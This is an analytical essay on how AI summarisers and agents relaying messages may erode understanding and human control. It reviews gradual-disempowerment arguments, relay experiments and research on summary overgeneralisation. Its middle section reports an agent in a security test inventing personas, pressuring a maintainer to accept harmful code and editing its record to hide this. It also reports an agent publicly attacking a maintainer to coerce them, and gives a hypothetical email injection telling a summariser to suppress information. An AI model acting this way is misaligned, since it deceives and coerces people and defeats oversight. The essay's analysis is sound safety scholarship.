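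Corti's *Developing the cyranoid method* gives examples of irrelevant replies that people did not challenge. One participant, reading on a screen, asked about a strike on the London Underground, received a reply about a celestial being with divine powers, and answered "Fair enough."

Giving up on Cleverbot was often sensible, because it managed to clarify things only about 22% of the time when asked. But participants who didn't know they were talking to a chatbot got the same sort of nonsense and still asked for clarification more often. When the chatbot asked for clarification, people tried to give it about 84% of the time, and neither the screen nor knowing about the chatbot made a significant difference. So people still cooperated with a machine but were less likely to ask it for clarification themselves.

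Corti and Gillespie suggest that people might make less effort with a partner just because they know it is artificial, even if it were indistinguishable from a human. They were guessing about the future from an experiment with a very poor chatbot, and people have since had years of practice with much better ones. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested newer language models and found that each was unreliable in its own way once a conversation went beyond a single turn. In one example, DeepSeek flagged a problem but still gave a wrong answer, which it corrected only after the user questioned it.

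An AI intermediary also differs from Cleverbot in having a person behind it. The manager may not bother to question his summariser, but he might still question the engineer. But if he suspects that her drafter chose the word "likely", he may see no point in asking what she meant by it. Labelling AI-written text is more honest, but it could then make readers less likely to ask. Corti and Gillespie did not test either possibility.

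### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument about control begins with why governments and companies serve people at all. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that they do so because people influence them. Some of this influence is explicit, as when people vote, strike or choose what to buy. The rest is implicit and comes from institutions needing people's work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

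Most people can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI does that work, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what those workers want. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Some of these people can refuse an order they find abhorrent, and a government that mistreats too many people may lose their support. AI could do the work of officials and soldiers and generate the revenue that now comes from taxpayers.

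Culture, which Kulveit and colleagues take to include beliefs and customs as well as art, has depended on people to preserve and spread it. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with their community. If AI systems can create and spread ideas on their own, a harmful idea could keep spreading despite the damage it does to people.

This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to a faster competitor, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Each AI system could do exactly what its user asked while people as a whole lost influence.

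Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses reinforce each other. A company that replaces its workers with AI can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that make replacement easier, and on advertising that makes it popular. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, the payments protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

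In the milder outcome, people get richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what the state does. In the more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

The best historical support comes from states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can become more independent of their citizens, because they need less tax from them and can pay for the loyalty of elites and the army. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Much therefore depends on whether votes and property rights can protect people whose labour is no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they can, but don't estimate how likely or how fast the decline would be. *Why do we need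 social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### What the argument says about communication

Kulveit and colleagues discuss communication in only a few places. They say AI already influences what people create by suggesting phrasings, and that people may come to experience culture mostly through AI intermediaries that select, interpret and personalise it. Politicians might still pass laws but ask AI which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Public consultations and protests might lose their influence, because a state that no longer needs people's cooperation can ignore them.

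Their possible remedies include AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with the pace of competition, so they do not argue that delegates are harmful in themselves. A delegate that people could not correct would be unlikely to represent them faithfully, so the proposal depends on how faithful such agents turn out to be.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. These teams might be more efficient but produce work that expresses different values from the work people would do without AI. If the teams outcompete people working without AI, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values even though every team still includes a person. For example, the engineer's company might require staff to approve all messages, yet reward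 those who approve the drafter's text without changing it.

### Small harms before a large one

The decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe need not include a disaster, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how small harms might lead to one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Discussions of such risks from AI usually concern what she calls the decisive kind, in which an extremely capable system causes a sudden catastrophe. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event triggers a collapse.

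Her main scenario is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and messages that imitate trusted senders have made people doubt their private correspondence too. Surveillance has grown, many jobs have disappeared and markets have become unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents, markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust what they read or those in charge, so they cannot agree on how to restore order. Governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

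Poor communication makes recovery from this catastrophe harder, though it does not start it. A society whose members trusted each other's messages might have suffered a terrible month from the same attack instead of collapsing. However, the harms to communication in the scenario come mostly from fakes and deliberate manipulation. A summariser that accidentally drops a caveat is a much weaker example, and Kasirzadeh does not claim that such errors alone would bring society close to collapse.

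Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. These connections could make a collapse global, but they are a less convincing reason why nobody could ever rebuild. She also responds to the objection that such a process is too complex to predict, saying that researchers should monitor and simulate it. She does not say where the threshold for collapse lies, so for now it would be hard to tell a society approaching it from one that is adapting. Neither she nor Kulveit and colleagues test whether the small effects accumulate.

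### When only one of them declines

*Memetic Capture* (2026) shows how easy it is to conflate understanding and control. In its account, a distorted culture produces distorted politics, which produces poor economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. Its evidence is that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. But those algorithms mainly choose what people see and do not rewrite what one person tells another. Each later step would also need separate evidence.

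People could understand each other less without losing control. The captain at Tenerife misunderstood his clearance while in full control of his aircraft. Similarly, suppose the manager's digest keeps leaving out the engineer's caveats, and he announces a launch date that the supplier cannot meet. He has misunderstood the engineer, but the decision was his, and he can change the date or stop using the summariser.

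People could also lose influence while still being understood. For example, a city might use AI to collect residents' views on a new road. Even if the AI reported every view accurately and officials understood them all, residents would lose influence if the city got most of its revenue from data centres and followed an AI planning system because neighbouring cities did. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison with Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern technology has strengthened ties between tribes and spread their art and knowledge more widely, yet these cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

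Other work on control supports treating mutual understanding and control separately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to get what they want, or by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. None of these requires people to misunderstand each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people could keep their formal authority, and even prosper, after losing any real influence. But it stresses that depending on AI need not lead to this, and it counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

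Losing understanding and losing control can each make the other worse. Managers cannot use their authority to solve problems they have never heard of, and citizens who misunderstand each other will find it harder to organise. An institution that no longer needs people's cooperation has less reason to check that it has understood them.

Understanding and control need different measurements and different remedies. To check whether understanding has declined, researchers could compare what writers meant with what readers took them to mean. For control, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes. Requiring summarisers to keep every caveat would help the manager understand the engineer, but neither would control the launch dates if the company let an AI system set them.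 If a person had to sign every decision, people would keep formal control, but the signer might rely on a bad summary.

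## The view that sudden failures or public resistance matter more

In the arguments for gradual harm, the decline is long and nothing interrupts it. Some critics think a sudden failure could do more damage, and do it sooner. Others think people would notice the decline and resist it. Someone can hold either objection without holding the other.

### The case for sudden loss of control

Kasirzadeh contrasts her gradual scenario with the older and better-known fear that a superintelligence, an AI system more capable than people, will suddenly take control. Her main source for this fear is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have goals that are good for people. His instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would have reason to do some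 of the same things, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off, because these help with almost any goal.

Bostrom's example is an AI whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could harm people without any hostility towards them, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material for paperclips. Each gain in computing power makes it better at gaining more, and harder to stop. Kasirzadeh points out that the scenario has no limit like the one on predators, whose numbers fall when they eat too much of their prey and go hungry.

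The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, holds that an existential catastrophe is by nature "the decisive moment of human history". If he and Bostrom are right, people would get no chance to learn from their first serious mistake. That is a good reason to prioritise sudden loss of control even over more likely harms. But neither of Bostrom's theses shows that a superintelligence would have a harmful goal, or that it could get far enough ahead before anyone stopped it.

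### Smaller failures

An acute failure can also involve a single message. Suppose a customer asks the engineer's delegate whether the March launch is certain, and it replies that the supplier may be late. The reply is polite and accurate, but it reveals confidential information. A drafter might have written the same sentence, but the engineer could have deleted it before it was sent.

An intermediary may also obey somebody who has no right to instruct it. An email to the manager could contain text meant for his summariser, telling it not to mention the supplier. If the summariser complied, his digest would still look normal.

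An agent may deceive the people it writes to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

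Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. This is roughly what Bostrom's second thesis predicts, though on a very small scale.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often such agents misbehave elsewhere. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules, although it sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

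When AISI published its report, it could not yet tell how far the agent had believed it was dealing with real people. Other developers' models can behave similarly. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Another case happened outside any test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting tool, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind (Anthropic, 2026).

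Agents can also do harm because their instructions are wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An agent handling someone's work email could make a similar mistake if that person told it that everyone in a thread was a colleague, when a customer had just joined.

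None of these agents was an ordinary email assistant, so the cases show what agents can do but not how often office agents do it. The cases also came to light fairly quickly. The AISI agents had been misbehaving for three days when the security team noticed unusual data transfers, and the team stopped every run within about an hour. Nothing similar alerts people when a summary omits a caveat. Sudden failures could do the most harm, which is a reason to put them first, but people are more likely to overlook gradual ones.

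Sudden failures could also be frequent. The research organisation RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life as agents spread. The total harm could then be large even if people dealt with each incident promptly.

### The case for public resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence makes the next one easier. Jedlička expects some changes to provoke opposition that slows, redirects or reverses them.

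One reason is that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers may blame AI for job losses that bad management caused, and their anger will still have political effects. People can also come to see a technology differently after years of accepting it.

Public anger has more effect when people organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and others attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt the data AI systems learn from. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may organise better than earlier workers did. He also expects a countermovement of "AI-loyalists", whose income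 depends on the technology and who would defend it.

Countries could take different paths because of their institutions. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Early choices can also be hard to undo. The North's victory in the American Civil War helped one railway gauge replace more than twenty others, and Jedlička expects early decisions about AI to have similarly lasting effects.

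His last mechanism is psychological reactance, the tendency to try to win back a freedom that seems threatened. A manager might switch off an AI drafting tool because it keeps correcting his tone, even if the corrections are good. But other people may become attached to AI systems and resent attempts to restrict them.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI change how it develops. On this view, a forecast of disempowerment could alarm people enough that they prevent it from coming true.

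Some of these mechanisms fit the gradual view well. If early choices are hard to undo, a company that has dismissed everyone who used to read the mail may struggle to go back. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His argument makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it does not show that resistance would succeed.

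### How the gradual view can answer

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that resistance, too, works only while institutions need the people who resist. A strike does much less harm to a company that can use AI workers instead, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it forms.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that limits on AI would last. The more profit a limit costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it. If only some countries accept limits, the strongest economies may end up in countries whose people have the least influence. The researchers therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, though they think people can still intervene now.

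Jedlička's objection is strong if people resist while institutions still depend on them. Screenwriters, for example, could strike because studios still needed their scripts. The objection becomes weaker with each job that AI takes over.

A dramatic incident can make resistance come sooner, because it gives politicians an occasion to call for new laws that thousands of slightly misleading summaries would not. AISI disclosed its incident on August 4, 2026. Two days later, according to Forkast, the US congressman Ted Lieu said the findings made it more urgent to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year.

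Jedlička exaggerates when he describes the feedback in Kasirzadeh's account as purely reinforcing. Her curve of rising risk has dips that represent local recoveries, and she asks at what point stabilising responses could no longer contain the damage. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, so conflict in her account can speed up a collapse. But part of Jedlička's criticism stands, because she does not work out how early or how strong resistance would have to be to prevent a collapse.

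### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI calls for emergency measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they expect AI to change society the way earlier technologies did, as people gradually find uses for it and organisations adapt. They present this as a forecast of the median outcome, not a certainty.

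In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan separates four stages: the invention of a method, the products built on it, their early adoption and the later adaptation of society. For email, the method is the language model and the product is a summariser. Early adoption is a few managers trying it, and adaptation comes when a company starts to assume that nobody reads the full message. If that last stage takes years, people have time to notice what they are losing.

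Large customers can get AI agents soon after release, because a company like OpenAI can switch its agents on for them by default. But offices may take much longer to rely on the agents and change how they make decisions.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means many separate defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares resilience with nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint". In an office, resilience might mean that staff approve sensitive messages, keep the originals and have a number to call when something looks odd.

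The follow-up notes that many readers accept its account of AI's economic effects but not its views on safety. This is consistent, because slow adoption does not rule out a sudden failure. The AISI agents attacked a real project during a test, and slow adoption by offices would not have prevented that. But the outcome supports the case for resilience, because a maintainer unconnected to the test stopped the harmful code.

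*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and stresses how much superintelligence could change. Wishful thinking may explain the essay's popularity, but that does not make its argument wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost self-evident to those who hold them. They also find it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 won them supporters, because their thesis does not depend on one model. By the same reasoning, one impressive model would not refute it. A better test would be how quickly organisations hand over decisions to AI.

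### Gradual and acute harm compared

| | Gradual harm | Acute failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Many small omissions, or many separate decisions to let AI do people's work | One harmful action, whether from a fault, an attacker or an agent pursuing its task |
| Onset | No clear date | A particular message or action |
| Warning signs | Fewer questions and phone calls; decisions that rest on summaries alone | Near misses, unusual data transfers, suspicious requests |
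| Who notices | Perhaps nobody, unless someone compares practices over several years | A recipient, a security team or the public |
| Reversibility | Easier early on, harder once skills and staff have gone | People can stop an agent but cannot recall a secret; a takeover might be permanent |
| Remedies | Checking summaries against originals; monitoring across many sectors | Approval before sending, limited access, emergency shutdown |

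The remedies for the most serious risks also differ. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a sudden takeover. For accumulating harm, she wants many oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Central control might prevent the release of a dangerous model while nobody notices that ministries have stopped confirming their instructions.

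### When ordinary losses end in a sudden failure

Some harms belong in both columns of the table. An article in Lawfare argues that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves some out, and that analysts should also take a structural perspective. Abbaschian's example, in which a head of state's message passes through two AI assistants, shows this kind of risk, because nobody attacks the system and no part of it obviously breaks.

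Suppose the message is about warships and a disputed strait. The head of state tells his assistant to write to the defence ministry "about moving the ships", meaning only that the ministry should prepare. The assistant writes that the ships should move, and a reader of the letter can't tell that the instruction could have meant something else.

The ministry's assistant mistakes the letter for an order, which is easy to do because, as Abbaschian points out, official orders and queries can look nearly identical. The minister reads a two-line summary without a "perhaps" or an "if necessary", assumes that the head of state meant exactly that, concludes that the matter is urgent, and sends the ships. Abbaschian cites research that officials tend to defer to what software tells them.

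For the navy on the other side of the strait, this is an acute failure that happened at a specific time. An investigator looking for its cause would find only an unclear request and some plausible readings of it, any of which would be harmless in an everyday email.

The ships sail because nobody asks the head of state what he meant. The ministry may once have called his office to confirm every such letter. After the assistants had gone several years without a serious mistake, officials could reasonably have begun to skip the calls, since skipping one saved a few minutes and almost always made no difference. This gradual change would have removed the protection against a sudden failure.

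The software project in AISI's test was still protected because a person examined the code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If maintainers start approving code based on an AI summary, the next attempt may succeed.

A sudden failure could also restore a lost habit. If the ships turned back in time, the ministry would probably insist on a phone call before the next deployment, though it might not think to require one for its other letters.

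## Does a message survive being relayed by AI?

In the invented example of the ships, each AI assistant passed on the message with a little less doubt in it. Several experiments have now measured how much of a text survives when AI systems relay it, and the result depends heavily on their instructions. A capable model told to pass on everything can lose almost nothing over six relays, but a model told to pass on "the important parts" drops most of the details, and hedges are among the first things it leaves out.

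### A hundred relays

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent texts through chains of 100 AI agents and ran each chain 100 times. Each agent was a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and saw only the previous agent's message and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." After the last relay, one more step rewrote the text for a human reader.

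The first text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, 8.8 survived on average. Most of the losses came in the first 20 relays, and the story shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always survived, but only about half of the hedges were left after one relay. The story contained only two hedges and one place name, so these rates rest on very few examples.

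For the second study, the researchers wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from one that called their benefits "speculative" to one that called them "mathematical fact". The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10. After 100 relays, they all scored near 4.4, so a reader could hardly have told how confident each version had originally sounded.

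A balanced text about data privacy set out three points of view. On average, 0.91 of them survived, though the researchers counted keywords and may have missed some paraphrases. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. The relayed versions rarely took a side, but they tended to replace "some people think" with a neutral list of considerations. A similar change to the engineer's email would turn "a colleague disagrees" into "there are scheduling factors to weigh", and her manager would no longer know there was someone to ask.

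The fourth study used texts with four arguments each, about new apartment buildings or a controversial campus speaker. Arguments that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their key terms, compared with 14% for less persuasive ones. Arguments for and against survived about equally well. When each argument was relayed separately, the persuasive ones had little or no advantage. A valid but unfamiliar concern therefore seems most at risk of being lost when it is in the same message as familiar ones.

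The last texts were social media posts about changing jobs. The most emotional posts lost more than three points of intensity on a seven-point scale, while moderately emotional ones lost less than one. Anger, anxiety and joy usually remained recognisable, but disgust did so in only 4% of chains. A final rewrite for a human reader cut the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious from 96% to 27%, and most of the others now sounded hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training models to be helpful also teaches them to be positive. If so, the final rewrite matters more for office use than the hundred relays before it, because a summariser always writes for a human reader.

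### What readers made of the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed people either an original text or its relayed version, with about 200 participants for each kind of text. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while readers of the relayed story answered 42% correctly. Most readers of the relayed story knew what the renovation would cost, but almost none knew who had opposed it. They rated the story as less informative, so some may have sensed that something was missing.

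People found the relayed sweetener texts more credible than the originals, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers see a danger in text that loses information while gaining authority. But the lower recall was found with a different text, the library story, so no single text showed both effects. The sweetener originals were also rather strange. One hedged almost every clause and another called doubt "pure delusion", so readers could reasonably prefer something in between.

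Readers rated the relayed text about the campus speaker much less fair to both sides (4.5 out of 7, down from 6.5). Their opinion on inviting the speaker was the same, but they were less confident in it. Emotional posts seemed less genuine after the relays, and readers felt they understood the writer's feelings less well. Of these tests, this one came closest to measuring mutual understanding, although nobody checked the readers' impressions against what the writers had felt.

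### Does AI add certainty or remove it?

Whether AI makes a claim sound more or less certain depends on how certain the text was to begin with. The hedges in the library story disappeared quickly, while the strongest claims about sweeteners became milder.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when five other models rewrote sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Four of the five raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative scientific sentences and lowered it in 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. In one radiology example, a model turned a possible sign of lung disease into a definite one. Overall, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. People who write about risks and forecasts tend to hedge, so models will make their messages firmer more often than milder.

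The two studies differ on whether assertive or hedged texts move further. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the most assertive texts moved further than the most hedged ones. That may be because their assertive texts included obvious exaggeration, such as "mathematical fact" in a description of a diet product, whereas Belem and colleagues used sentences that scientists and doctors had written.

A missing hedge doesn't always make the reader overconfident. In the library story, a councilman's objection that the timeline was unrealistic belonged to a group of claims that disappeared as fast as the hedges. A reader who never hears the objection doesn't know that there is a problem.

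### When the AI has to pass on everything

Some of these losses come from the instruction: an agent told to keep only the important parts of a story may leave out a councilman's name. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instead told each agent to pass on the complete message, a work brief with 12 facts such as who owned a task and when it was due. After six relays, a strong DeepSeek model had kept at least 97% of the facts in every format tested. It kept all of them when told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A very small model kept only 61% to 82%.

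Zeng also swapped a correct name for a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains. The wrong name was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The later agents had no way to detect the error, so they copied it as accurately as everything else.

Zeng, an independent researcher working alone, used artificial briefs full of exact facts. The experiment shows that names and numbers can survive, but gives little evidence about a phrase like "likely in March". Other work supports the main point about instructions. An earlier study found that AI agents relay rumours accurately, but its agents were explicitly told to be "as accurate as possible". When *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the test without that instruction, the agents no longer relayed the rumours accurately. Translation is harder still, because every step has to change the words. In *LLM as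 a Broken Telephone* (2025), longer chains of translations generally distorted a text more.

People use a summariser to have less to read, so it can't pass on everything. They could tell it to preserve certainty, but this only partly works. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and leave the certainty unchanged, the share of news-style rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty were then roughly balanced, but that doesn't help someone whose own sentence was changed.

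### Three relays of the engineer's email

Suppose the engineer's email about the launch passes through three AI relays before her manager reads it, and each relay keeps what it classifies as important. If a detail has a half-life of *h* relays, its chance of surviving *n* relays is (1/2)^(n/h). The table applies this formula to the half-lives from the library story.

| Kind of detail | Half-life in relays | Survives one relay | Survives three relays |
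|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges and claims | 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Quotations, percentages, durations | up to 3 | up to 79% | up to 50% |
| People's names, dates, vote counts | 7 to 57 | 91% to 99% | 74% to 96% |
| Place names, sums of money | over 100 | over 99% | about 98% or more |

"March" would probably reach the manager, but "likely" would have only a one-in-eight chance of reaching him. Without it, he would read her forecast as a definite date.

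Real losses don't follow this formula for long. It predicts that almost no hedges would remain after 20 relays, but in the actual chains the losses slowed and the number of details settled at about nine. Presumably, if several agents have treated a detail as important, the next one will too.

The first AI step deserves the most attention. In the scientific sentences that Belem and colleagues studied, most changes in certainty happened in the first rewrite, and the next four added little. Most of the losses from Zeng's strong model likewise happened when it first put the brief into a new format. Radiology reports were an exception. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of sentences that had become more certain grew from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five.

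### What a single summary gets wrong

An ordinary message passes through perhaps one to four AI steps, and the reader can usually open the original. Studies of single summaries are therefore a better guide to everyday use than studies of 100-step chains.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the source. For example, a summary might turn a finding about some patients into a statement about patients in general, or a result into a recommendation. The three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models rarely did. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion. The researchers also counted slight errors, such as changing "patients improved" to "patients improve".

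One possible cause is that models rate sweeping statements as more convincing than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), their ratings were higher than those of both laypeople and scientists.

These summaries come from older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that read many documents and write a report. For each main claim, one AI searched the cited documents for support and another searched for reasons to doubt it. A third then judged whether the claim went further than the evidence, and found a material overstatement in 25% to 27% of claims by OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, 45% to 54% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% by Gemini Deep Research. Severe overstatements were much rarer, at most 3% for Sol.

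Combining documents that disagree is harder than shortening one email, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a simple summary. Summarising thirty messages from a divided team is closer to what the research agents had to do.

In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) scored AI summaries of 114 meetings on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model reached 0.94 for covering what was discussed, but no model averaged more than 0.58 for accuracy. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells such summaries, and they used AI to score the summaries against reference notes that were largely AI-made. The gap between the two scores still suggests that a summary can mention every topic and get the details wrong.

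Some mistakes occur before summarising begins. *OSynth* (2026) reports that transcription errors in meeting notes fall mostly on names, numbers, dates and technical terms. Apart from technical terms, which the library story did not test, these details mostly survive relays fairly well, so a wrong date could persist through many relays. Signs of a speaker's doubt may also be lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos tended to remove conversational hedges.

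For news, Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT misrepresented 15% of stories and Gemini 34%.

### Would a person do better?

A human assistant would also leave things out. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite decades of research finding that people who retell a story simplify it, forget its source and express less doubt. But people tend to pass on emotional content, which the AI chains toned down.

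When researchers have compared AI with human writers, the humans have mostly done better. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of medical articles with summaries that experts had written of the same articles for doctors. The AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a sweeping conclusion. If 20% of the experts' summaries had one, about 55% of the AI summaries would. But experts writing for a medical publication set a high standard, and a colleague summarising a meeting from memory might do much worse.

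Belem and colleagues also applied their measure to human-written news about the same scientific findings. Certainty had changed in 24% of these texts, compared with 44% to 75% of the AI rewrites. They warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since journalists had other goals and more context. Larger models did not reliably change certainty less often. Claude's rate fell from 75% in its smallest version to 56% in its largest, while the largest GPT model did no better than the smallest.

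None of these studies gave people and AI the same messages and instructions over several relays, so we don't know whether a chain of human assistants with laptops would have preserved more of the library story.

### Remembering what was agreed

A message can also survive word for word while its status changes from a suggestion to an agreed plan. Suppose the agent suggests to the manager that they hold the press date until the supplier confirms, and he changes the subject. If the agent later tells the engineer that this is the plan, she receives a clear message about an agreement he never made. This would not count as a loss in the relay experiments.

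*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether agents can avoid this mistake. In 160 invented scenarios, an agent proposes a standing rule, such as declining sales pitches without asking. The user accepts the rule in one version of the conversation and ignores it in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

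No combination of four models and four memory systems got both versions right more than 23% of the time. Agents that were given the full conversation scored only 3% to 14%. Many agents acted on proposals that the user had ignored, but low scores don't always mean recklessness, because an agent that asked for permission every time would score zero. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, remembered an ignored proposal, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

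One memory system often failed to record whether the user had accepted, while another stored this information but often failed to retrieve it. When the agent was given the full conversation, 71% of the errors occurred even though the evidence was available to it.

Chen and colleagues had some success by making agents track acceptance, as Clark and Brennan's account of common ground would suggest. They added a ledger of who proposed what, whether the other person accepted it and where it applies, and made the agent check it before acting. With one model and memory system, unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%, and the share of pairs handled correctly rose from 21% to 51%.

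Real agreements are often less clear than those in the test. In a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly. Agents tended to treat implicit acceptance much like no response, and a ledger can't include agreements that the agent failed to recognise.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would use real work emails. Before sending one, each writer would note privately how likely its forecast was, what it depended on and who disagreed. Some readers would get the full email, others an AI summary, and others a summary of the same length by a human assistant. Another group would get thirty full emails but only as much time as it takes to read a digest of them, because a busy manager without a summariser doesn't read everything carefully. The comparison with the full library story didn't account for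 that.

All the readers could open the original or ask the writer a question. The researchers would compare what readers believed with the writers' notes, then repeat the test with two, three and four AI steps and with current models. They would also record how often readers opened the original, and whether they did so when the summary left out something important.

Losing a few hedges would be acceptable if people who read a digest understood the writers at least as well as people who had to skim thirty emails. But the losses in these experiments would be serious for ordinary offices too if digest readers missed the supplier problem and never opened the original email because nothing in the digest looked wrong.

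## Do readers still form a true picture of the writer?

A message can keep every fact and still give its reader a false impression of the sender. When the engineer writes her own email about the launch, the manager learns her forecast, but he also gathers that she is worried, knows the supplier and took some time over the explanation. These impressions help him decide how much to rely on her. An AI drafter can change them even if she approves every word.

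*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this so far. The study used paragraphs from 2,939 UK writers and ratings from 11,091 readers to look for *distortion*, a systematic difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and through the writer's own words.

### The same person in two versions

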